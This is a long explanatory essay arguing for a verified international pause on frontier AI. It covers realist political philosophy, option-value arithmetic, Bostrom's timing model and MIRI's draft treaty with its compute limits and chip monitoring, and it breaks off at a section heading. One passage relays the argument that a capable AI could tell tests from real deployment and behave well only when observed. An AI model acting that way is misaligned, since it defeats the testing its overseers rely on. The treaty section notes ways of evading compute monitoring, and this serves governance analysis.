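# Bold action to keep AI decisions reversible: pauses, compute agreements and verification as a middle course

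## Two fears about AI strategy and the proposal meant to answer both

AI strategy is the study of how governments, companies and other institutions should handle the development of very capable artificial intelligence. One family of proposals asks governments to halt or cap the most advanced AI work by international agreement, with checks that every party complies. Their proponents mostly present the halt as a way to gain time and protect revisability rather than as a step towards an ideal society. Revisability means the practical ability of later people to change or undo a decision without unbearable losses. Examples include Plan A, published by the AI Futures Project in 2026, and a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). These proposals can fairly be called a "middle course" because they lie between letting AI develop unchecked and designing the future outright.

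Few peacetime acts of government compare in scale with such a halt. Anthony Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that many of the world's largest companies have put AI at the centre of their plans, and that investment in it runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A worldwide halt would require governments that distrust one another to order those companies to stop, check each other's compliance, and keep this up for years.

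Yet supporters call stopping work on artificial superintelligence (ASI) the humble choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that in any field where failure would be disastrous, a wise engineer's most basic skill is to know what lies far beyond present understanding and leave it alone. On this view, building ASI is arrogant because people know so little about it, and stopping means admitting that.

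Whether one action can be both bold and modest depends on two fears, one of grand plans and the other of irreversible mistakes. Different people usually hold these fears.

### What a halt would stop

Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They set up a network containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, feed it a vast amount of data, and let an automatic procedure nudge the numbers until the outputs improve. This process, from start to finish, is called a training run. The engineers know how they produced the system, but they cannot simply look at the numbers to see why it does what it does. This is one reason alignment, getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, is hard.

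Training uses compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the number of single arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, that it performs. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes a little over three months on 30,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A run of that size needs buildings, power lines and a large order of hardware from very few suppliers, which is why people who want to restrain AI usually start with the chips.

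Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Several companies openly say they are trying to build it. Part of the worry is how fast AI could improve. AI systems can do AI research, and if they do enough of it, better systems produce still better ones, with less and less waiting for human researchers. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists this among the premises from which Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue that superintelligence is coming. Very fast progress of this kind is called an intelligence explosion.

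In a toy model of an "explosion" in AI research, the first doubling of research ability takes twelve months, and each doubling halves the time needed for the next. The doublings take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, so an infinite number of them would fit into 24 months. Real progress would hit limits long before the 24 months were up, because of chips, electricity or the time that experiments take. If each doubling is harder than the last by enough to cancel the added research ability, there is no explosion. Nobody has settled which pattern holds. But in the fast pattern, most of the change arrives in the last few weeks, when institutions have the least time to notice an error and respond.

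### Realist modesty

Distrust of grand designs is much older than AI. Realist modesty is the view that flawed, self-interested people should seek tolerable, correctable arrangements rather than perfect ones. Most of what follows draws on a theologian, a philosopher of science and a political scientist.

The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr spent the 1920s as a pastor in Detroit. According to Modern Age, the city's labour conflicts convinced him that liberals, both religious and secular, had failed to reckon with the egoism in all human action. They saw people as essentially harmless and wanting to live in peace. Niebuhr thought the will to live easily turns into a will to power, even in good people. Law & Liberty's *Reinhold Niebuhr, Christian Democratic Realist* quotes his view that every human achievement, whatever the idealist's motives, contains "some corruption of inordinate self-love". If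 Niebuhr is right, replacing bad rulers with well-meaning ones removes only part of the danger, and well-meaning rulers may be slower to suspect themselves.

The chapter *Justice* in the Oxford handbook on Niebuhr explains that his idea of justice lets people correct injustices without believing that perfect justice is possible. Like democracy, it yields "proximate solutions to insoluble problems". Proximate justice is a settlement that people can live with, criticise and then improve. The ideal of love still matters because it gives people a standard for judging what they have achieved. But institutions have to work for people who do not love each other, and *Love and Justice* stresses that Niebuhr thought love impossible as a complete social ethic.

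Niebuhr warned against inaction as well as pride, so this is not advice to do nothing. He began as a pacifist but came to accept the use of force, including atomic weapons. He wanted the powerful to be suspicious of their own motives. The Carnegie Endowment (2021), in an essay on his relevance to American foreign policy, emphasises his attention to the unintended consequences of US power and his call for restraint.

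Karl Popper made the distrust of grand designs more exact. In chapter 9 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he contrasts two ways of reforming a society. The "Utopian engineer" first fixes the ultimate aim, then draws up a blueprint of the whole society that would realise it, and only then looks for means. The "piecemeal engineer" may privately hold an ideal too, but works by finding and fighting the greatest and most urgent evils. Popper's case for the piecemeal approach contains two tests, which he often treats as one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* usefully separates them.

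The test of limited aim is whether a policy attacks a concrete evil or pursues a final good. Popper preferred attacking evils, partly because people who suffer can judge for themselves that they suffer, and others can hardly deny it, whereas hardly anyone can judge a blueprint for an ideal society. This makes it easier for people to agree, and so to act by compromise and democratic vote. Ideals can also change. A project that takes decades will pass to successors who may no longer share the original aim, and the sacrifices made for it will then have been for nothing.

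A reform passes the test of small scale if the reformers can learn from their mistakes. Popper wanted them to alter one institution at a time, such as by introducing a new kind of insurance, a new tax or a penal reform. If the change goes wrong, the damage is modest and people can see what caused it. If everything changes at once, nobody can trace an effect to its cause, and powerful interests become attached to the experiment's success. Popper considers the objection that engineers plan whole factories in advance. He replies that they can do this because every part of the plan draws on a long history of small trials and failures, and that wholesale planning works only within the range of that experience.

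A policy can pass either test and fail the other. Wartime rationing targets one concrete evil but affects every household in the country. The socialist commune in an isolated village that Popper discusses is tiny, but its founders still try to remake the whole structure of a society.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom reached a similar conclusion by studying how administrators work. *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (Lindblom, 1959) describes two methods of making policy. Officials who use the "root" method clarify their goals, survey every option, and apply a theory to predict the results. Those who use the "branch" method compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, choose one, and repeat the process. Lindblom calls the branch method "muddling through" and defends it. In his example, explaining how schooling, housing, jobs, policing and race relations together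 produce juvenile delinquency would require a social theory that no scholar has, but an official can choose between two versions of juvenile court procedure by looking only at how similar changes turned out before.

Lindblom claims that a policy-maker who moves by small steps "avoids serious lasting mistakes", and he gives four reasons:

- Earlier steps have taught the policy-maker what further steps of the same sort are likely to do.
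- No step has to be a final answer, so nobody needs to make a big jump that would require predictions beyond anyone's knowledge.
- Each new step tests the predictions behind the previous one.
- The policy-maker can often repair a past error fairly quickly.

Some people in practical fields still admire the method. Acquisition Talk's *DoD should control R&D programs incrementally, not through lifecycle controls predicted up-front* (2020) uses this passage to argue against the US defence department's habit of estimating a weapon programme's whole lifetime cost before the programme starts.

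### Mistakes that allow no second try

All of this assumes that someone is still around, and still free, to make the correction.

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) writes about existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a world stuck permanently in some terrible condition. Lock-in is the general term for a state of affairs that has become impossible or prohibitively difficult to change. Ord argues that existential risks "require foresight rather than trial and error", because they allow no second chances. In Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), he remarked that humanity mostly learns through trial and error, which only really works while people can still feel the sting.

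Ord opens with a story from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962, American warships were dropping depth charges as warning shots on a Soviet submarine, B-59, whose crew had lost radio contact and did not know whether war had begun. The captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On the three other submarines sent to Cuba, the agreement of those two men would have been enough to launch it. B-59 needed a third man's consent only because the flotilla commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard, and he refused.

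Yudkowsky has pressed the argument hardest for AI, and the engineering cases in *Irretrievability* are more useful than the slogan that humanity gets "one try". NASA's Viking 1 lander reached Mars in the 1970s. Its designers had foreseen that something might break after launch, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 controllers sent an update to fix a battery problem, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and nobody ever made contact again. The mistake disabled the very system built for correcting mistakes, which makes this case especially worrying for anyone who hopes to keep AI decisions reversible.

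The Mars Observer, an $813 million probe launched in 1992, went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that propellant vapours leaked past a valve over eleven months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on Earth reproduced those eleven months. The third case is the Maginot Line. France studied the lessons of the First World War and spent eleven years preparing for the next war, but fell in 1940 to an invasion through the Ardennes forest. Its generals had expected an attack by that route to take long enough for them to respond.

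The argument about AI is that developers will eventually need a theory of how to survive AI that could kill everyone if it turned on them. They can get evidence for this theory only from AI that lacks that capability, because a failed experiment with AI that has it would kill everyone. The two situations differ in many ways, and an especially troublesome difference is that a capable system may be able to tell which situation it is in. Yudkowsky compares the problem to trusting someone with a billion dollars because they behaved well with ten dollars, when that person can work out when stealing would be worth it.

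Critics have answered Yudkowsky for years. A comment under *Irretrievability* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who accuses him of conflating the claim that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they cannot learn anything from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano expects developers to learn a great deal from ordinary research, with plenty of trial and error on weaker systems. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) also asks what "first critical try" means and whether developers must get alignment right on it. Others suggest that several superintelligences might hold each other in check, so that humanity could survive one going wrong.

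Yudkowsky denies ever saying that nothing can be learned from earlier systems. In response to the checks-and-balances idea, he argues that there would be only one try at the whole scheme, including its checks.

That reply seems correct, but it proves less than it appears to. By the same reasoning an ordinary start-up gets only one try, as he says himself, and nobody calls for a treaty against start-ups. The case for a treaty depends on how much is lost if the attempt fails and how well lessons from safe systems transfer to dangerous ones. Another commenter under the essay makes roughly this point, calling the dispute a quantitative one about transfer that the essay's arguments cannot settle. Yudkowsky's analogies give good reason to expect some failure of transfer but do not show how much.

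Lock-in can also happen without anyone dying or any machine malfunctioning, if a government, a company, or a faction inside one controls a superintelligence that obeys it. Popper thought democracy's great merit was that citizens can remove bad rulers without bloodshed. Even a dictator needs soldiers, clerks and engineers, who can refuse orders, as Arkhipov did. A ruler whose machines do those jobs needs far fewer people to cooperate. Such a regime might make its hold on power permanent, leaving its victims no later chance to try something else.

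### What each fear does to the other's remedy

Niebuhr, Popper and Lindblom recommend small steps followed by correction. For someone who fears irreversible mistakes, this remedy fails when it is most needed, as Lindblom's four reasons for it show. First, past steps are a guide to similar steps, but the step to a system that could overpower its makers is unlike the earlier ones in the respect that matters. Second, avoiding big jumps requires somebody to control the size of the steps. In an intelligence explosion, a series of ordinary product decisions, each a modest improvement on the last, could add up to a jump that nobody chose. The third and fourth reasons are that the next step can test a prediction and repair an error, but an irreversible mistake may leave no next step. William MacAskill also argues, in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), that the speed and scale of the change rule out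 muddling through.

So people with this fear favor larger measures. Ord calls for "decisive steps" to end the period of rising risk, and for institutions that ensure humanity never once suffers such a catastrophe. Meeting that demanding standard for AI would require an authority that knows where the chips are and what their owners do with them, and that has the power to stop people who disobey.

A realist would ask who staffs this authority. On Niebuhr's account, they will be people whose self-interest colours even their best intentions, acting for states whose self-interest is cruder still. Niebuhr did not believe in world government either. Popper's objections to the Utopian engineer also apply with little change. A halt would hurt many people for a long time, from investors to patients waiting for a drug that AI might have helped to find. Officials who must enforce it will learn to discount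 complaints, and so will miss the reasonable ones. They will pass their powers to successors who may want to use them for other purposes. The larger the intervention, the larger its unintended effects, which Popper expected to force the planner to improvise anyway.

A realist can go further and argue that an authority strong enough to prevent every irreversible mistake with AI might be impossible to remove later, in which case creating it would itself be a lock-in. This is the danger of decisive design, which means using one large intervention to fix the shape of the future according to a plan.

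The quarrel is odd because both camps describe human beings in nearly the same way. Niebuhr could have written Ord's description of "flawed decision-makers, working with strikingly incomplete information" in a sermon. Popper's remarks about engineers can also be turned against the AI companies. If wholesale construction is safe only within the range of experience that small trials have supplied, then a company that trains a superintelligence is running a very large experiment on everybody, outside that range. A consistent Popperian would have to object to this as much as to any five-year plan. When AI development is a race, carrying on as before is not the cautious default that incrementalists usually assume it to be.

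### Drastic means, provisional ends

The middle course is an attempt to take both fears seriously through drastic, coordinated action whose stated aim is only to gain time and keep later correction possible. Its advocates are committed to two claims, and someone could accept either while rejecting the other.

They claim that drastic measures are needed because voluntary pledges, or a law in one country, would let the race continue elsewhere. The measures must bind all the major developers, and governments must be able to detect cheating. *AI Ethics*, from the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped, agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that psychological pressures are driving developers and governments recklessly forward, but is less hopeful than they are that anyone can delay superintelligence worldwide.

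They also claim that the halt would leave open what kind of future people eventually choose, including whether they build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own, and they describe the choice as between rushing ahead and taking the time to do the job properly. Yudkowsky made a similar point earlier in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He did not claim that any of the difficulties he listed would be beyond human science given a hundred years and unlimited retries; his concern was that people would have too little time and too few attempts to solve them.

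The definition leaves out several plans that resemble the middle course. A permanent ban is drastic but not meant to be provisional. A plan for one country to reach superintelligence first and then use it to police everyone else is also drastic, and it is a clear case of decisive design. Other cases are harder to place. Aguirre pairs restraint with a positive programme, since his subtitle covers both why to "close the gates" to superintelligence and what people should build instead. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a halt that, as Ethics Unwrapped describes it, would last until alignment is guaranteed. Their halt has a condition for ending but no date, and engineers would find it hard to give such a guarantee.

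The middle course can claim to pass Popper's test of a limited aim, but not his test of small scale. Some of Popper's own remarks support it. He thought that a concrete, achievable aim can justify temporary measures, while a remote ideal cannot. He also did not consider worldwide institutions utopian in themselves, and believed that institutions to prevent armed aggression between states were not even very difficult to establish. But he objected to reformers who promise to proceed modestly after a single sweeping act. If small corrections are the right method afterwards, he argued, then the sweeping act was probably unnecessary. His example was Lenin, who brought back money and markets after the attempt to abolish them had wrecked the Russian economy. Defenders of a halt can reply that Lenin survived his error and had time to reverse it, but that with superintelligence there might not be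 time.

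## When a drastic delay is the cautious choice: the reasoning with numbers

In the 1970s, two papers about forests gave economists a way to value the ability to change a decision later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers an authority deciding whether to keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) studies plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. An authority that spares the trees this year can still fell them next year, but it cannot undo felling them, even if it learns that they were worth far more than the timber or the road. Arrow and Fisher concluded that planners should adjust the expected benefits of an irreversible decision "to reflect the loss of options it entails" (quoted in Sunstein, 2008, *Two Conceptions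 of Irreversible Environmental Harm*).

Planners usually took the simpler approach of replacing each uncertain benefit with its average and choosing whichever option came out higher. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, concedes that this may seem irrational, but adds that generations of cost-benefit analysts did it, himself included. Using averages this way means planning as if nothing more will be learned, even when new information is on its way. Henry showed that planners who rely on averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they have no particular dislike of risk.

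The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that may contain valuable genetic material. If a planner waits, preserving the forest brings 320 if it contains the material and 60 if it does not, while clearing it for farmland brings 140 either way. The planner can therefore find out first, then get 320 by preserving the forest or 140 by clearing it. Committing today to preserving it permanently brings 320 or 60, and clearing it today permanently rules out the 320.

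Option value is the extra worth of a choice that leaves other choices open until more is known. Call the later benefits of a preserved forest P and those of a developed one D, and let E stand for the average over everything that might happen. Fisher's formula for option value is then:

E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

The first term is what people get on average if they learn before choosing, and the second is what they get on average if they choose first. The difference is never negative, because people can always ignore extra information, but it is zero if nobody learns anything.

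So irreversibility alone does not justify delay. Arrow and Fisher accepted that an irreversible project can be worth starting at once if its immediate benefits are large enough. Their result and Henry's also concern all-or-nothing choices, and economists have since argued about whether the irreversibility effect extends to choices of degree. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, argues that the effect holds more widely than most economists recognise but fails in some cases, such as when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

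### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a superintelligence that turns out well is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth 0, and living on with present AI is worth 40. Suppose also that building now carries a 50% chance of catastrophe. Building now is then worth 50 on average, which is more than 40, so somebody who had to choose today, once and for all, should build.

Now add a delay that lowers the value of either outcome by 5 but lets people learn whether building is safe. Half the time they learn that it is safe, so they build and get 100. Half the time they learn that it is unsafe, so they stay with present AI and get 40. The average is 70, or 65 after subtracting 5 for the delay. That is 15 more than building now, even though nobody has made the technology any safer. The whole gain comes from the cases where people learn that building is unsafe and don't build.

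If people learn nothing during the delay, they face the same gamble afterwards and have lost 5 by waiting, which leaves 45. The option value is the difference between 65 and 45, which is 20. If they have only some chance of learning the answer, the delay is worth 45 plus 20 times that chance, so it is worth the same as building now when the chance is 25%.

A delay can also be worthwhile if people use it to make the system safer. Cutting the risk from 50% to below 45% would justify the delay even if people learned nothing from it.

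This reasoning assumes that people who get bad news can hold off building. If competition forces them to build anyway, the news is worthless and the value of delay falls back to 45. A delay may also collapse into a race before anyone has learned anything. If the race carries the original 50% risk, a collapse leaves 45, and delay is still better than building now as long as the chance of collapse is below 75%. But rivals might stockpile chips during the delay, then restart in a hurry and with more hostility. If that raises the risk to 70%, a collapse leaves only 25, and delay is better only if the chance of collapse is below 37.5%.

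| Chance that the delay collapses | Value of delay if the race carries 50% risk | Value of delay if the race carries 70% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65 | 65 |
| 25% | 60 | 55 |
| 50% | 55 | 45 |
| 75% | 50 | 35 |

Building now is worth 50 in every column. By one estimate, a deal of this kind has about a 50% chance of collapsing. At even odds, delaying is worth more than building now in the middle column and less in the right-hand column.

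The two weaknesses also compound. If a delay has a one-in-four chance of collapsing into the more dangerous race, it needs about a 67% chance of teaching people what they need to know to be worthwhile, up from 25% before.

The case for a delay therefore depends on what people learn from it, what they give up for it, and whether its collapse would leave them worse off than if they had never tried. Someone who is very frightened of superintelligence can still reject a particular treaty if they think it will break down and make the race worse.

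### Whether waiting teaches anything

Arrow and Fisher's authority learns about the forest whether or not it cuts any trees. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning. A biologist, for example, can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without felling it. In dependent learning, only development produces the information, as when an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development but doesn't settle how much, since an exploratory well is much smaller than an oil field.

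AI safety researchers can study existing systems for years without training a more capable one, but they may need to train one to settle Christiano and Yudkowsky's dispute over how well lessons from existing systems apply to more capable ones.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. In the model, a firm scales up a technology and can never scale it back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator about the dangers, but cares less about harm to others or stands to gain more from success. The regulator gets the best worst-case protection from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may go in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in.

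The regulator does not need to set a minimum speed. A firm that goes slower than the cap does so because it sees value in waiting for possible bad news, and society shares that benefit. Of the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator would still want to carry out later. But the model has one firm and one regulator that can enforce a hard cap. It leaves out the foreign rivals that would make a treaty necessary for a real cap.

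How much safety a given delay adds is harder to estimate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its chips among customers, capabilities research and safety research, using the AI Futures Project's judgments as inputs. At full speed, the step from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. With a cap on risk, which Gan represents as a twelve-month pause at the start, the chance falls to 40%. On the illustrative scale above, that would raise the value of building from 25 to 55, even after subtracting 5 for the delay.

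For those two figures to fit together, each month of safety research at the usual effort must remove about 8.3% of all later danger. Gan then tries a more drastic schedule, in which the laboratory puts every chip into safety research for a year and then follows its original development path twelve months late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so the original path takes an eighth of its chips instead of half, and the rest can continue safety work. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only about 70% as productive as in the main estimate. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

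These results depend heavily on how productive safety research is, which, as Gan says, nobody has measured. To stay under the model's ceiling on monthly danger, the laboratory has to halve the danger of its final system nearly six times. With all chips used for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 of the 30 available months. If research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no schedule can stay under the ceiling and within a one-year limit on delay.

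The 75% figure is also contested. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is based on a much more pessimistic guess about how fast people will learn. Its drafters think that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but might not be enough. Supporters of a one-year delay and supporters of an open-ended halt therefore disagree largely about how hard the research is. A year or two of serious, well-funded safety work would provide evidence about that difficulty, which is a reason to set the length of a delay by results rather than fix it in advance.

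### What delay destroys

Sunstein accepts the logic of option value but warns that every option may bring irreversible losses. A country that cuts its carbon emissions cannot recover the money it spends on new equipment, and may turn to nuclear power, which has permanent risks. He argues that waiting to learn makes sense only if people lose very little by waiting. With AI, the obvious irreversible loss from delay is the people who die in the meantime.

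The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest version of this objection in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), although his earlier book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread the fear of a catastrophe. He compares building superintelligence to operating on a heart patient who will die without the operation and may die during it, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that cured disease and ageing could prevent most such deaths.

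Bostrom's simplest calculation compares building now with never building. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If their mortality stayed at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. A 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth about 40 years, so building now raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. Bostrom does not recommend this gamble, and goes on to models in which people can wait.

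In the first of these, safety work shrinks the risk at a steady rate while people go on dying at the usual one. The best waiting time is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1 in 40) and m₁ is the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400). If the logarithm is negative, people should launch immediately. With an initial risk of 50% and safety work that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is a little over nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19%. With the same initial risk, if safety work removes only a hundredth each year, people should launch immediately. If it removes nine tenths, the best wait is under two years, because the risk falls so quickly. With an initial risk of 5% and the one-tenth rate, people should also launch immediately.

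Bostrom's formula is less of an argument against delay than its reputation suggests. Plan A would move superintelligence from about 2030, when its authors expect it if nothing changes, to about 2040. Someone who puts the risk at 50% and expects moderate progress on safety can get roughly that delay from the formula while counting only the interests of people now alive. The formula does not support waiting many decades unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but real.

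The argument from information is much weaker with Bostrom's values. In the illustrative example, people who heard bad news kept a life worth 40 out of a possible 100. In Bostrom's, they keep 40 years out of 1,400. At a 50% risk, building now is worth 700 years, and a perfect test of whether it is safe raises that only to 720. At his death rate, such a test would justify waiting at most about fourteen months. A person's view of delay can therefore depend heavily on how good they think life without superintelligence is compared with life with it.

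Bostrom's later models allow for people who discount the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives, and both mostly lengthen the best wait somewhat. The results change more when the pace of safety research can vary. Bostrom expects rapid progress once researchers can probe the finished system, followed by diminishing returns. The best pause is then short and near the end, often lasting months or a few years, and in some cases people should hurry through the earlier stages to reach it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is another case of dependent learning, because most of the useful information is available only to those who have nearly built the system.

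The replies vary in strength. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper abhorrent in present circumstances, which is more a judgment than a rebuttal. A commenter in the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that the calculation leaves out nearly every moral and practical problem, including people's wish for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Bostrom answers that he is isolating one part of a more complicated ethical view and would not endorse that part as the whole.

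That concession matters a great deal, because the model counts an ordinary death and a death in a catastrophe the same. They may well be the same for the person who dies, but other people carry on after someone dies of old age, and nobody does after an extinction. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk.

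Bostrom's models also use too high a death rate. They assume that 1 in 40 people, or 2.5%, die each year. At 170,000 deaths a day, the actual figure is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of a world population of a little over eight billion. He chose 1 in 40 to give the right average lifespan, but it makes people die far too early, so the models count about three times as many deaths during a delay of a few years as would really occur. They also assume that the death rate drops at the moment of launch, although, as he says of AI just short of superintelligence, new treatments need trials and then years to reach everyone. Correcting either simplification would weaken the case for hurry, though people would still die during a delay.

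Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, replies that a slowdown need not hold up medicine much. He helped write parts of Plan A, which would let AI keep improving below an agreed ceiling, and he expects cures for cancer by about 2035 if it is adopted. If he is right, most of the medical benefit comes from AI well short of superintelligence. This is a good defence of pacing, but it helps the case for a full halt much less, because a halt would leave medicine relying on existing AI systems and ordinary research.

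Even the short pause at the end may need an agreement. Bostrom finds it most attractive for a leading developer to use its own lead to take extra precautions, because this requires no new authority and ends by itself. But he observes that any lead is now only months long. If American and Chinese projects are about equally advanced, he suggests, both might suspend large training runs for a fixed time, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle. Such a suspension would be hard to arrange for the first time in the weeks when it was needed.

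### Other dangers and the lost lead

While people wait for safer AI, they remain exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that a superintelligence might have helped them avoid. Alexander says that as the delay continues, the danger from AI falls and these other dangers rise, until at some point the delay has gone on too long. He thinks that point is decades away, not centuries.

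A rough calculation supports him on the first few years, at least for someone who cares only that humanity survives. If a year of research lowers the risk from AI from 20% to 18%, waiting improves the odds of survival unless the chance of extinction from other causes that year is above about 2.4%. At that rate, humanity would have less than a one-in-ten chance of lasting a century. Later, once further research lowers the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point a year, even a fairly small risk of extinction from other causes outweighs the benefit of waiting.

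The last irreversible loss is strategic. The AI Futures Project, whose figures Gan uses, puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. As *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* explains, a laboratory that is a year behind stays about a year behind if progress is steady, but in an intelligence explosion the first to get there could pull many effective years ahead. A country that had given up even a few months by pausing might then never recover its position.

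This is a powerful objection to stopping alone. It is much weaker when two rivals stop together, because the leader keeps its lead and the one behind no longer faces the prospect of permanent defeat. The lead is at risk again if one of them only pretends to stop.

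## What would be stopped, for how long and by whom

Governments persuaded that delay is worthwhile would still have to decide what to delay. The strictest detailed proposal would keep general-purpose AI roughly at its level on the day the agreement took effect, possibly for decades. Under the mildest, the leading companies would keep training new systems but take longer over each one. People call both "slowing down AI", which causes much confusion because someone can sensibly support one and oppose the other.

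### MIRI's halt

Aaron Scher and three colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team released *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025, and it appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. It consists of fifteen draft treaty articles with commentary. Scher and his colleagues call most of its numbers their best guesses.

The proposal's basic prohibition covers superintelligence, defined as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could enforce that ban as worded, because nobody can tell before training a system whether it will meet the definition. The proposal therefore sets limits on things inspectors can count, and governments would presume that anyone who exceeds those limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

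The main limits are on the size of a training run. The right-hand column below shows how long such a run would take on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters chose 16 chips as the largest cluster that anyone could keep without monitoring.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report and approval | A week to two years |
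| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than two years |
| Further training of an older model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | More than ten weeks |

A limit of 10^24 operations is low, since MIRI's *Summary* mentions an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times that many, starting with GPT-4. The drafters wanted a margin because methods improve, and a run of 10^24 operations will produce a more capable system when the agreement takes effect than it did in 2025. They point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which also set limits below what the signatories already had, and the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships.

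Developers who want to train in the middle band would have to hand over their code and give supervised access to their data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be there in person and approve the run in writing. Developers could use only techniques from an approved list. The agreement's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles or medical technology.

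In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 line, and the developers of many of them had released the weights, the adjustable numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. No treaty can recall released weights, so the MIRI draft lets people keep using older models and limits only how much further they can train them. That limit looks like the weakest number in the text. The drafters note that 16 unmonitored chips would need two years to reach the main ban's threshold, which makes cheating there impractical. By the same arithmetic, those chips would reach the limit on further training in about ten weeks. The drafters also worry about future methods that get much more out of this kind of training.

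Every larger cluster would have to sit in a declared facility. Countries would have 120 days from the start of the agreement to find these clusters, list them and bring them under monitoring. Private owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into somebody else's building and use it remotely. Nobody could move AI chips without 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory onwards, and the United States and China could together cap how many the world makes each year.

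Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, would remain legal, so ChatGPT and its rivals could continue in their existing versions. But if inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was being used for, their owner would have to switch them off.

### Why the halt includes research

The most controversial part of the MIRI draft covers research. It restricts work on:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly raise its capabilities or cut the computing power it needs
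- training that developers could spread over many sites to avoid monitoring
- more efficient AI chips, and better ways of making them

Officials would classify this work as either controlled or banned. Researchers could pursue controlled work under supervision, but nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish banned work. Research for particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal.

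The drafters cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a developer could do with 10^22 operations what now takes 10^24. A run that now takes two years on 16 chips would take a week, and inspectors would have no right to see it. A single invention can also lower the number faster than the trend. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations about sevenfold, which equals nearly two years of ordinary progress.

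The drafters concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they seem right that a halt lasting decades would require it, because a cap on computing operations becomes less effective each year that methods improve. Such a halt would also have to control what university lecturers may teach, which is a much larger intrusion than limiting a few enormous data centres.

### Who would be bound, and until when

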